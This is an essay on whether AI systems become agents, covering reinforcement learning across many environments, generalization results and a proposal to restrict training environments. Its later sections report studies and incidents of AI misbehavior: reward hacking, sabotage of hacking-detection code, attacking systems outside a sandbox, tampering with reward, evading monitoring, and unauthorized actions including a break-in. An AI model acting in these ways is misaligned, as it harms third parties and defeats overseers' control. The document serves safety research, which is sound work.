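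During pretraining, a model's outputs never change what it receives next, which is the strongest reason to deny that pretraining resembles an animal's environment. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that this prevents a pretrained model from being an agent. On his account, a system is an agent only if it learned to produce its outputs partly because of their later effects.

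Reinforcement learning can do this by passing credit back from later rewards to earlier actions. In one common method, Q-learning, the system keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of how much reward will follow from taking action $a$ in state $s$. After each action, it adjusts the estimate in proportion to the error

$$R + \gamma\,Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)$$

where $R$ is the immediate reward, $\gamma$ is a discount on future reward, and $Q(s',a')$ is the estimated value of the best action in the next state. Suppose one action gives a reward of 2 and ends the game, while another gives nothing but leads to a state where the agent can collect 10. With a discount of 0.9, the value of the second action rises toward 9, so the agent learns to give up the 2.

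By contrast, a model that predicts a fixed text cannot change what comes next. Even if a document would be easier to predict if it turned into a string of clichés, the model gains nothing by giving the first cliché a high probability, because the next token it sees is the one the author wrote. *instrumentality makes agents agenty*, a post on the forum LessWrong, similarly argues that a predictor that receives its score at once has no apparent incentive to take steps whose benefits come after the current prediction.

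Butlin allowed that a language model might look ahead to later words, but he would not count this as agency if it served only to predict the next word. Models that choose a rhyme in advance may be doing only that, so they are not clear counterexamples to his view.

In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2023), Butlin argues that systems trained by reinforcement learning meet plausible conditions for minimal agency. If he is right, the CoinRun agent is a simple agent and a purely pretrained language model is not one, no matter how much more it can do.

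Butlin accepts a surprising consequence of his account. If we trained a network to copy every action of a reinforcement learning agent, the copy would behave in the same way, but he would not call it an agent, because its training was never sensitive to what the actions achieved. Training history may be the right basis for deciding whether a system has goals of its own, but it is only indirect evidence of whether the system will select actions by their expected results, and two systems that behave alike present the same risks and uses.

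### Objections based on life

Other philosophers set a higher standard, which reinforcement learning would not meet either. In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) require an agent to produce and maintain itself, to have norms that come from its need to survive, and to be the main source of its interaction with its surroundings. A bacterium swimming toward sugar meets all three conditions. It builds its own parts, sugar is good for it because it would die without food, and it controls its own movement.

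They argue that ChatGPT fails the conditions about self-maintenance and norms, and partly fails the one about interaction. People maintain it and choose its objective, and it responds only when prompted. But they point out that a model's outputs become part of its input when it writes a long passage, and that software can use this to let a model direct more of its own activity.

AdA and the hiders would fail the same test, since they don't maintain themselves and their designers chose their rewards. We therefore can't use it to decide whether predicting text differs from acting in a simulated world. The test also concerns a different kind of agency from the one at issue here. A bacterium passes without comparing the results of different actions, and a machine that made elaborate plans could fail because it had no body to maintain.

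In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, Jaeger (2023) reaches a similar conclusion, partly by comparing the environments of organisms and algorithms. He argues that organisms live in a "large world", where information is scarce and misleading and most problems are not well defined, so they have to work out what is relevant before they can solve anything. He says algorithms operate in a "small world" of formatted data, where someone else has already defined the problem.

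This identifies a real difference between text and an animal's surroundings. People who describe a room may mention the open window and leave out the dust, so they have already done much of the work of deciding what matters. But Jaeger's claim that algorithms can't deal with ambiguity seems too strong. To predict text well, a model has to work out, for example, whether "it" refers to the student or the class in "The student chose the class because it was easy", an example from Millière and Buckner. The thesis also doesn't require ill-defined problems, since even regular tides count as environmental complexity.

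### Learning to act from records of action

A model can learn how to act by only observing. Andrew Lampinen and colleagues showed this in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023). They trained networks to imitate records of an expert that first experimented to find out which variables affected which, then used the results to reach a goal. The networks took no actions of their own during training. When later allowed to act, they also experimented, and they discovered and used causal links that had never appeared in the records.

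The result is compatible with the usual warning that correlations don't reveal causes, because the networks learned a method for finding links and then found the new ones by acting, which gave them evidence the records lacked. Lampinen and colleagues also found that language models could apply such strategies to new cases if their prompts included a few examples with explanations.

Text is full of people's actions and their results. This weakens the objection that pretraining has no consequences, although the model's own outputs still have none. For example, someone whose computer won't start may describe on a forum how they replaced one part at a time until it did. To predict such a discussion well, a model has to learn which test would make sense next, given the earlier results. Because the people who wrote the text chose their actions to reach goals, a model can learn strategies from them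 without having faced their problems.

David Silver and Richard Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that learning from human data is limited because it leaves people's mistakes uncorrected. A system trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might attribute physical events to spirits. To do better, it would have to make predictions, act on them and observe the results. Lampinen and colleagues' findings fit this argument, because their networks also had to act before they could find anything new.

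A model's training objective also doesn't establish what its goals are. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for concluding that models can only predict tokens because training rewarded prediction. Natural selection favored animals that reproduced, but animals do many things besides reproduce. Similarly, a low prediction error doesn't show that predicting well is the model's goal.

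Pretraining on varied text can therefore teach a model many ways of pursuing goals without giving it a lasting goal of its own. The prompt largely determines which goal its output serves. If a story breaks off while a thief is planning a robbery, the model may continue the plan, and if the text is a detective's notes, it may work out how to catch the thief. The CoinRun agent, by contrast, pursued the same goal in every level and had few ways of pursuing it.

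Adding reinforcement learning weakens this reason to doubt that a language model has goals of its own, because training can then favor outputs for their later effects. According to Millière and Buckner, Butlin's more recent work supports the view that many systems built on language models are agents by his standard. He doubts that most of them have desires in a fuller sense, because designers specify their goals and the systems don't acquire a unified set through learning.

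## Language-model agents trained across many environments

In reinforcement learning, unlike in pretraining, a language model's outputs can change what it receives next. In a simulated online shop, for example, the model reads a description of the current page and an instruction to buy a certain kind of lamp. It writes its reasoning and then an action. A program carries out the action and returns a description of the new page. The cycle repeats until the model finishes or runs out of steps. Another program then checks the purchase and assigns a reward.

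One common algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model attempt each task several times and compares the results. An attempt with reward $R_i$ receives the score

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{sd}(R)}$$

The algorithm then makes the text of attempts with positive scores more likely and the text of attempts with negative scores less likely. If two of eight attempts succeed and earn a reward of 1, while failures earn 0, each success scores about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, the model learns nothing from them. About 99% of groups of eight have mixed results when the model solves a task half the time, but only about 8% do when it solves the task 99% of the time. A model therefore learns less and less from a fixed set of tasks as it improves.

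### What researchers mean by scaling

Researchers have used the term "environment scaling" for several ways of giving agents more experience. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (Zhang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) separates three of them. Trajectory scaling adds records of agents working on the same tasks. Task scaling adds new goals, constraints or starting points but keeps the rules. Environment scaling changes the rules, such as which actions are possible, what they lead to and what the agent observes. In the simulated shop, trajectory scaling could mean buying the same lamp a thousand more times, task scaling could mean looking for a thousand other products, and environment scaling could mean moving to shops that have no search box or that run out of stock.

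To decide whether two environments really differ, they consider the probability

$$K_E(o', y \mid h, a)$$

that environment $E$ produces the next observation $o'$ and feedback $y$ when an agent with history $h$ takes action $a$. If two programs give the same probabilities, they are the same environment for the agent, however different their code. A new goal leaves these probabilities unchanged.

Zhang and colleagues argue, without running a training experiment, that agents need environment scaling to learn to cope with changes in the rules. They largely agree that more tasks may be enough for an agent that will always work under the same rules.

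Under the environmental complexity thesis, more tasks can also add complexity if they call for different responses, but more problems of a similar kind may add little. In *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data*, Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 25,000 or 81,000 real coding problems, and its improvement leveled off early in both cases. With the same amount of training, the smaller set plus 20,000 synthetic problems gave better results than the larger set on most coding measures.

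### Four hundred environments

In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2026) built 400 environments by hand. Each has a template for a question, a program that generates problems to fill it, and a program that checks the answers. In one environment the model has to sort numbers, in another it has to solve a Sudoku, and in another it has to find the integral of a function. Each environment can generate an unlimited number of problems.

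Each environment also gets harder as the model improves. It starts with its easiest problems, adds a harder level once the model solves at least 90% of the current hardest ones, and eventually drops the easiest levels. When Zeng and colleagues kept the difficulty constant, the model stopped learning if the problems were too easy and learned inefficiently if most were too hard.

To test the effect of variety, they set aside 50 environments and trained copies of four models on 1, 4, 16 or 256 of the others, with the same training setup. All four models did better on problems from the 50 unseen environments when trained on more environments. Even the single environment could supply endless problems, so a shortage of data can't explain the difference. Cobbe and colleagues found something similar with levels of a video game, but here the kind of problem varied.

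This is good evidence that variety helps, with two reservations. Zeng and colleagues used only one collection of each size, so the result for a single environment depends partly on which one they picked. A larger collection is also more likely to include an environment that closely resembles a test environment. A model trained on a dozen graph puzzles has an advantage on another graph puzzle, but it hasn't necessarily learned to adapt to unfamiliar rules.

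The rules hardly change between these environments. In each one, the model reads a problem, writes one answer and receives a score. By Zhang and colleagues' definitions, the 400 environments are arguably 400 families of tasks. They still require different responses, which is what matters for the thesis.

In a separate experiment, Zeng and colleagues used all 400 environments to train a model with 1.5 billion weights. Its developers had already trained it with reinforcement learning on about 136,000 problems for more than 20,000 GPU hours, until it stopped improving. About 1,100 more hours in the new environments raised its average score on six tests of mathematics, coding and logic by 3.37 percentage points. Continuing the original training for 3,600 hours raised the average by 0.49 points.

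The difference is large, but it may not be due to variety. The 400 environments also gave the model new problems and adjusted their difficulty, and a model that has learned all it can from one collection might benefit from any new one. Zeng and colleagues also trained a model that had no earlier reinforcement learning on reasoning. With the same training setup, it scored about 2 points higher after training on the 400 environments than after training on 103,000 mathematics problems. This model had not already learned all it could from either source, but the two sources still differed in how they set difficulty.

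### Training in one environment and testing in others

An agent that acts over many steps has more ways to become specialized, because it can depend on the wording of a particular environment's descriptions and on the commands available there. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, a study from Meta, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 8 billion weights in one of four text environments and tested it in the other three. The environments were a simulated shop (WebShop), a simulated household (ALFWorld), a simulated laboratory (SciWorld) and a box-pushing puzzle with a single box (Sokoban).

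The original model almost never succeeded in WebShop or SciWorld, so they prepared two starting versions. The first had a little reinforcement learning in WebShop. The second learned from expert demonstrations in SciWorld and from the model's own attempts in ALFWorld and WebShop. These are the success rates for the second version, in percent, with the training environment in bold:

| Training | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
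|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| ALFWorld | **82.5** | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| WebShop | 17.0 | **67.0** | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| Sokoban | 20.0 | 34.0 | **49.8** | 13.0 |
| SciWorld | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | **38.2** |

Training raised success by 20 to 61 points in the training environment and lowered it in all the others. With the first version, training lowered success in four of six comparisons. If practice in one environment taught a general skill of acting, success should have risen in most of these comparisons.

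Success in other environments fell by an average of 2.2 points after training in SciWorld, 3.7 after Sokoban, 4.7 after WebShop and 6.7 after ALFWorld. Liu and colleagues attribute these differences to how much information each state contains and how much planning the tasks require. They measured information by the length of the state descriptions, which averaged 1,572 characters in ALFWorld and about 2,850 to 3,110 in the others. They measured planning by the number of steps, counting each failure as 50 steps. The average was 34 steps in WebShop and 42 to 44 in the others.

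Two properties can explain many possible rankings of only four environments, and Liu and colleagues don't consider this part of their evidence conclusive. The amount of improvement might also explain the losses, since the model lost the most in other environments after training in ALFWorld, where it had improved most, and the least after training in SciWorld, where it had improved least. To test this, the researchers trained the model in Sokoban for twice as long. It improved by 68 points there, more than it had in ALFWorld, but still lost only 4.7 points in other environments, so the amount of improvement isn't the whole explanation.

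The realism of the training environment mattered little. ALFWorld and SciWorld both involve finding and using objects in rooms, but the model did worse in SciWorld after training in ALFWorld (10%) than after training to push boxes around an abstract grid (13%).

Liu and colleagues then tested the effect of information directly by adding irrelevant details to what the model read in about half the training episodes. For example, a room in ALFWorld might contain a monitor showing a shopping page. For the second version, the added details raised success in the other environments by a relative 7.0% after training in ALFWorld, 33.4% after WebShop and 5.7% after Sokoban, compared with the same training without them. After WebShop training, average success elsewhere was 17.7% with the details and 13.3% without them, but it had been 18.0% before any of this training. The details mostly reduced the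 losses caused by training, since the model still did worse than it had at the start in eight of nine comparisons.

Irrelevant details may help by making accidental patterns less useful, so the model has to rely on the relevant words, much as varied drawings discouraged memorizing in Chan and colleagues' experiments. These details don't make an environment more complex in the thesis's sense, since they don't require new responses.

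Reasoning in words before each action made a much larger difference in some cases. Without it, the model trained in ALFWorld succeeded in WebShop 1.0% of the time instead of 30.5%. It still improved by 51 points in ALFWorld, so a test in the training environment would hardly have revealed the problem.

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, found less damage. They trained models with 3 and 7 billion weights in one of five environments at a time. Learning transferred well within an environment. For example, training the larger model on easy WebShop tasks raised its score on hard ones by 60 points. In environments the models had not trained in, scores rose by an average of only 3.3 points for the smaller model and 3.4 for the larger. Scores rose in 28 of these 40 comparisons and fell in 12.

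Both teams trained models in ALFWorld and tested them in WebShop. Liu and colleagues' second version fell from 38.3% to 30.5%, while Xi and colleagues' larger model rose from 28.6 to 34.3. This may be because Liu and colleagues' model had already learned from examples in WebShop, and training elsewhere undid some of that learning. The two teams also used different models and training settings, so we can't attribute the difference to any one cause.

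The worst transfer that Xi and colleagues found was from BabyAI, a simulated grid world, to WebShop. After training in BabyAI, the larger model's score in WebShop fell from 28.6 to 10.3, apparently because the model had learned a shortcut. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues think the model had come to depend on that list, which WebShop doesn't provide in the same way. This can't fully explain the result, because the smaller model's score in WebShop rose from 15.3 to 28.4 after the same training.

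Training in a second environment didn't always help either. The larger model scored 38.3 in WebShop after training in TextCraft, a game about crafting items, but 23.0 after further training in BabyAI. The order of training also mattered, as models that trained in BabyAI and then in SearchQA, which involves answering questions with a search engine, scored 15.6 points higher in TextCraft than models that trained in the reverse order. Training in all five environments, one after another or mixed together, gave good results in those five but left no unseen environment for testing.

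### One computer and many harnesses

In *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two models in a single environment that allows many kinds of action. The environment was a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer where the models could run commands, edit files and install software. The models trained on general reading tasks, with the documents stored as files, and were then tested on other subjects.

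The weaker model, with 4 billion weights, had its scores rise from 32.5% to 53.3% in mathematics and from 49.3% to 63.3% in chemistry when it could use the sandbox. It also needed an average of 7 turns per task instead of 24. When Cheng and colleagues put the training documents in the prompt instead of in files, it reached only 37.7% in mathematics, so having to explore the computer seems to have helped. A stronger coding model with 30 billion weights improved from 23.9% to 36.1% on long documents, but its other scores changed by 3 points or less, and some fell.

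This is task scaling, because the computer's rules never changed. But a model may need more kinds of response on a computer where it can write any program than it would need for a hundred puzzles, so counting environments is a poor way to measure variety.

Bai, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, kept the tasks and the underlying environment the same but varied the harness, the software through which a model acts. A harness gives the model its instructions and tools, shows it the results, manages its record of earlier steps and sets the working procedure. Bai and colleagues made three versions of each of the five parts, which gives $3^5 = 243$ combinations. In one version of the tools, for example, the names were meaningless and there were extra tools that did nothing.

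They trained models on 18 of the combinations, chosen so that every pair of versions from two different parts appeared exactly twice. They then tested the models on 18 new combinations and on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, which the models had not used in training. With GRPO, a model with 4 billion weights averaged 39.0, compared with 29.8 after the same amount of training on a single harness. A model with 30 billion weights averaged 42.8, compared with 37.3 on a single harness.

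Training on more harnesses did not always help. On one set of tasks, the smaller model improved by 11.4 points when it trained on 3 harnesses instead of 1, and by another 4.0 points when it trained on the chosen 18. Training on 18 random harnesses gave worse results than training on the chosen 18, and so did training on all 243, even though the 243 included the ones used in the test. The training budget was fixed, so each of the 243 harnesses appeared with only about 20 tasks, compared with about 270 for each of the 18. Adding harnesses can therefore leave too few tasks per harness for a model to learn from.

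In this experiment, training for flexibility also barely reduced performance on a single harness. The larger model scored 59.6 on that harness after varied training and 59.8 after training on it alone. An animal would usually have to give up more to be able to handle conditions it rarely meets.

Bai and colleagues treat variety in harnesses as separate from variety in environments. Many of the harness changes do create new environments by Zhang and colleagues' definition, because they alter what the agent can do and observe. Changing a harness is a little like changing an animal's senses and limbs while keeping its habitat the same. AdA never faced such a change. The tasks stayed the same, so the harness experiment is also one of the cleaner tests of whether varied rules make an agent more flexible.

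### Success on assigned tasks

These experiments all measure how well a model does what someone has asked, not whether varied training gives it goals of its own, makes it hold on to a goal without being told to, or leads it to act without instructions.

Bai and colleagues come closest to measuring persistence. They examined records of 200 tasks for each harness and found that models with varied training were better at tracking their progress, following procedures and recovering from errors. Recovering from errors helps an agent pursue a goal for longer, and this persistence is part of agency. But the task supplied each goal, and the model had no reason to keep it after the task ended.

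Persistence is also hard to separate from competence. Xi and colleagues describe an agent that trained in ALFWorld and then had to answer a question in SearchQA. It repeated almost the same search until it failed, while an agent trained in SearchQA refined its searches and found the answer. Counting attempts might make the first agent seem more persistent, although it was only stuck.

Researchers could test for goals and persistence by extending Zeng and colleagues' method. They could train copies of one model in 1, 16 or 256 interactive environments, with the same total training. They could then interrupt each copy with an unrelated request and see whether it returned to its task, cancel the task and see whether it stopped, or leave it in an environment with no task. The comparison should use tasks that all the copies can complete. Otherwise, a copy might stop early only because it couldn't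 complete the task.

If the copies with more varied training did better on new tasks but still stopped when told to and did nothing without a task, variety would have made them more capable without making them more self-directed. If they kept working on canceled tasks or began projects nobody had requested, that would be much stronger evidence that variety makes AI systems more agentic. Researchers would still have to check what the training had rewarded, since a model that was never rewarded for stopping might keep working for that reason, regardless of how many environments it was trained in.

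## Limiting training environments to hold back general agency

If varied environments help to make AI systems agentic, developers might be able to keep a system from becoming a general agent by restricting the environments it trains in. The argument has four steps:

1. A system becomes a general agent only if its training rewards it for pursuing many goals in many kinds of situations.
2. Training on narrow, bounded tasks doesn't reward this.
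3. A system trained only on such tasks will therefore stay closer to a tool, which does a particular job and then stops.
4. A collection of such tools can do most of what people want from AI.

The argument for limiting training environments assumes that general agency requires variety, but not that variety is enough to produce it. It also depends on the restricted tools being useful, because developers are unlikely to accept a restriction that makes their systems much worse.

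### Services, scientists and open-ended search

The engineer Eric Drexler made the best-known case for narrow tools in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expected AI to develop as a collection of services, each delivering a bounded result with bounded time and resources. One service might translate documents, another might design circuits, and others might help people build new services. These limits apply to a service's task rather than its knowledge, so a translation service may need to know a great deal about law and cooking, but its job ends once it has translated the document.

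Drexler's proposal is weakest when people connect the services. If software passes a goal to a planning service, sends the plan to other services and returns the results to the planner, the whole system selects actions by their expected results, even if no part of it was trained in a varied environment. The proposal therefore has to limit how people combine services as well as how they train them.

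*Environments as a bottleneck in AGI development* (2020), by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, contrasts two hypotheses about how special an environment has to be to produce general intelligence. Under the "easy paths" hypothesis, there are many environments where generally intelligent systems do far better than others and ordinary training can find such systems. Under the "hard paths" hypothesis, these environments are rare, even among complex collections of tasks. Restricting environments is much more promising if the hard paths hypothesis is right, because developers could avoid general agency by not building the few environments that lead to it. Ngo's *Safety via selection for obedience* (2020) considers keeping a rich environment but designing it so that agents succeed by following instructions.

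Yoshua Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, proposed a "Scientist AI" that would form theories to explain data and answer questions, with estimates of its own uncertainty, but would not act in the world to reach goals. They describe agency as a combination of intelligence, goal-directedness and opportunities to act, and want to restrict the last two. The training environment would still be varied, because explaining data from many fields calls for many different responses.

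Research on open-ended learning goes in the opposite direction, toward systems that keep producing new problems and solutions. In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020), Adrien Ecoffet, Jeff Clune and Joel Lehman described a tension between control and creativity: people want such a search to surprise them, but some surprises may be harmful. Edward Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, gave a definition that makes the tension clearer. Let $\ell(t,T)$ be an observer's expected error in predicting a system's product number $T$ after seeing the first $t$. The system is open-ended for that observer if its products are novel and learnable:

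$$\ell(t,T') > \ell(t,T) \ \text{ for some } T' > T, \qquad \ell(t',T) < \ell(t,T) \ \text{ whenever } t < t' < T$$

An open-ended system's products eventually become harder to predict for an observer who stops learning from them, though continued observation improves prediction. A safety test is also a kind of observation, so a test of today's products becomes a worse guide to later ones. *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems* (Sheth et al., 2025) raises similar concerns about predictability and control.

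Hughes and colleagues count DeepMind's AlphaGo as open-ended, although it plays only the board game Go. A single narrow environment can therefore keep producing novelty if it contains an opponent that improves, so limiting the number of environments would not prevent open-endedness.

### What each restriction removes

Developers could use fewer environments, shorten the tasks, block access to live tools or remove competing agents. These restrictions work in different ways, and developers could use any one of them without the others.

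Training in fewer environments would probably reduce general competence. RLVE's models did better on unfamiliar problems after training in more environments, and the models in the Meta study mostly got worse in other environments after training in one. But an agent with a narrow training history can still have preferences that its training never required, as Brown and Young found with their maze agents.

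Shorter tasks remove the reward for preparation. Suppose an agent can give up 5 units of reward at the start of a task to get a tool that adds 1 unit at every step. Getting the tool loses the agent 2 units in a 3-step task but gains it 45 in a 50-step task. Training only on short tasks would therefore discourage it from gathering resources first. The limit might not hold exactly after training, since some versions of AdA kept improving when given more attempts than they had in training.

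Keeping training tasks short can also leave a system less reliable on long ones. If a system gets each of 100 steps right 99% of the time and can't recover from errors, it completes the task only 37% of the time. Developers therefore have a strong incentive to train it on long tasks, where it can learn to recover. But in July 2026, OpenAI said that the persistence that lets its long-running models work on hard problems also gives them more opportunities to take unwanted actions.

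Cutting off a system's access to live tools during training protects the outside world, but it may change little about what the system learns. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, a perfect offline copy of the internet would be the same environment as the original, so an agent would learn the same things from it.

An agent trained only on copies of real environments would also learn without its mistakes harming anyone, and people might then use it where its mistakes could. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in evaluations that led to incidents, the company had told its models that their surroundings were simulated. Its preliminary investigation found that the models may have interpreted evidence of a real internet connection as consistent with a simulation. An agent trained only on copies could similarly learn that apparent consequences are never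 real.

Removing competitors from training would prevent the kind of arms race that produced shelters and locked ramps in hide-and-seek, but it would not prevent planning, which the Sokoban agent learned without competitors. An agent that has never met a deceptive rival may also be easy to deceive, because its training never rewarded checking a second cue.

### Goals that narrow training hides

Restricting the environments can also make it harder to find out what a system has learned. The CoinRun agent appeared to have learned to pursue the coin until researchers moved it. If a situation that would expose an unintended goal occurs in 1 of every 10,000 episodes, a test of 1,000 episodes has about a 10% chance of including it. If the restriction removes that situation, no amount of testing in the same environment will reveal the goal.

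Developers could train a system narrowly and test it widely, since a test need not change the system's weights. I think this is the best version of the proposal, but it is unstable because the natural way to fix a fault found in a wide test is to train on the situations that exposed it, which adds back the variety that narrow training left out.

### Narrow training with broad effects

The argument also depends on narrow training having narrow effects. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered requests for coding help with code that had a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. On eight selected questions unrelated to code, the trained model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none.

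When the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the resulting model showed almost none of this behavior. The flawed code was therefore not enough by itself, and what it implied about the assistant seems to have mattered. Betley and colleagues also found a weaker effect when they used the same amount of training but repeated a smaller set of examples. This gives the argument some support, because the behavior spread less to other tasks when the training examples were less varied.

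In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues studied reward hacking, which means earning a reward without doing the intended task, in a setting closer to ordinary training. They gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning in real Anthropic coding environments where cheating was possible. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in tests that had nothing to do with getting a better score. When asked to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

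Ordinary safety training on conversations made this model behave well in similar conversations, but much of its misbehavior in agentic tasks remained. More varied safety training worked better. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable also reduced the broader misbehavior by 75% to 90%, although the model still cheated.

Anthropic later trained one of its large models on 80 real environments that models had exploited or that reviewers had found exploitable. In simulations, the model attacked systems outside its sandbox, tampered with its own reward and tried to evade monitoring. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less. The 80 environments differed in many ways, but cheating could earn a reward in all of them, much as reaching the end of the level always earned the coin in CoinRun.

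Response breadth may explain the spread. If a language model uses one internal representation of what sort of assistant it is to guide many behaviors, training that changes this representation for one task will also change its behavior on others. A network that had learned only to write code would have far fewer other behaviors to change. None of these experiments compared training in a few environments with training in many, so they don't show that narrow training is more dangerous. But they give reason to doubt that a pretrained model will stay narrow just because its later training was narrow.

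Anthropic says that defective environments contribute disproportionately to misaligned behavior. This offers another reason to use fewer environments, because people can check a smaller set. If 10% of environments are defective, a random set of 10 has a 35% chance of containing no defective ones, while a random set of 50 has about a 0.5% chance. But if the total amount of training is the same, a defect in the smaller set will affect five times as much of it.

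### Variety that developers already have, and want

Limiting training environments suits systems trained from scratch for one job much better than it suits language models. Before reinforcement learning begins, pretraining has already exposed a language model to people pursuing all sorts of goals, and networks can learn strategies from such records without acting. Developers would have to restrict the pretraining text as well, and they would lose much of what makes the model useful.

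AI developers also have commercial reasons to add environments. TechCrunch, citing The Information, reported in September 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on reinforcement learning environments over the following year. Anthropic has since said that by spring 2026 it was producing environments faster than ever, and faster than its systems could vet them. Zhang and colleagues call scalable environments "inevitable rather than optional" for general agents.

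Cost puts some limit on training environments. Liu and colleagues point out that interactive environments are expensive to build and sometimes infeasible for private business systems. A company that needs an agent for one stable job may be happy with narrow training. But specialization has to offer some advantage to survive competition, and in the harness experiment the more flexible model did almost as well on the single harness as the model trained only on that harness.

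### The training pauses of 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI both interrupted parts of their training in 2026. In April, Anthropic froze changes to its production environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as reward hacking and broken tasks, and restored them only after repairs. After its summer incidents, it paused higher-risk environments for unreleased models for several weeks, and by August 31 it had resumed most of this training. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the company wanted time to add real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes.

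In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced on August 18 that it was pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. The company cited its agents' break-in at the AI company Hugging Face and early evidence that its Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it tested its models and safeguards at a smaller scale.

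OpenAI paused training again in September after a research model gained limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on October 1. By then OpenAI had barred internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

OpenAI took its frontier training environments off the live internet but kept them varied. Madhyamam's *ഇന്റർനെറ്റില്ലാതെ എ.ഐ പരിശീലനം!*, a report in Malayalam, describes an "Offline World" of stored web pages where models can still practice searching and using web applications. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report, OpenAI said on November 18 that these environments would stay off the live internet and that it would require stronger evidence of aligned behavior throughout training. Models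 in use inside the company can still get broader access to the internet, code and internal systems, and OpenAI relies more on alignment and monitoring for those models.

The summer and autumn pauses were responses to incidents, not tests of whether fewer environments produce less agentic systems. Both companies changed their monitoring and security at the same time, and neither trained a matching model under the old conditions. So even if their later models behave better, we won't be able to attribute the improvement to restricted environments.

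### Testing the restrictions separately

Researchers could test the proposal with small agents in simulated worlds, switching each of the four restrictions on or off. Three training runs for each of the $2^4 = 16$ combinations would produce 48 agents, and researchers could estimate each restriction's effect by comparing the 24 agents trained with it to the 24 trained without it. All the agents should get the same amount of training. A simulated outside world could replace the real internet. It would keep the effects of an agent's actions from one episode to the next in the "live" condition and reset between episodes in the other.

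The researchers should run the experiment twice, once with untrained networks and once with networks pretrained on the same text. They would first have to check every reward for loopholes, because a loophole might change the agents' behavior more than any of the restrictions.

Researchers could then give the agents the tests of persistence and unrequested action suggested earlier for language models, and check which agents gathered resources they didn't need. To test Drexler's idea, they could connect several restricted agents with software, give the combined system the same tests, and compare it with an unrestricted agent on a set of useful jobs.

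The case for limiting environments would be strong if the restrictions reduced unrequested goal pursuit in both pretrained networks and networks trained from scratch, and the connected tools still did the useful jobs well. If the restrictions worked only in networks trained from scratch, developers of language models would have to change pretraining or limit what models are allowed to do in use. If the separate tools stayed within their tasks but the connected system did not, the restrictions would have to apply to the software that connects them.
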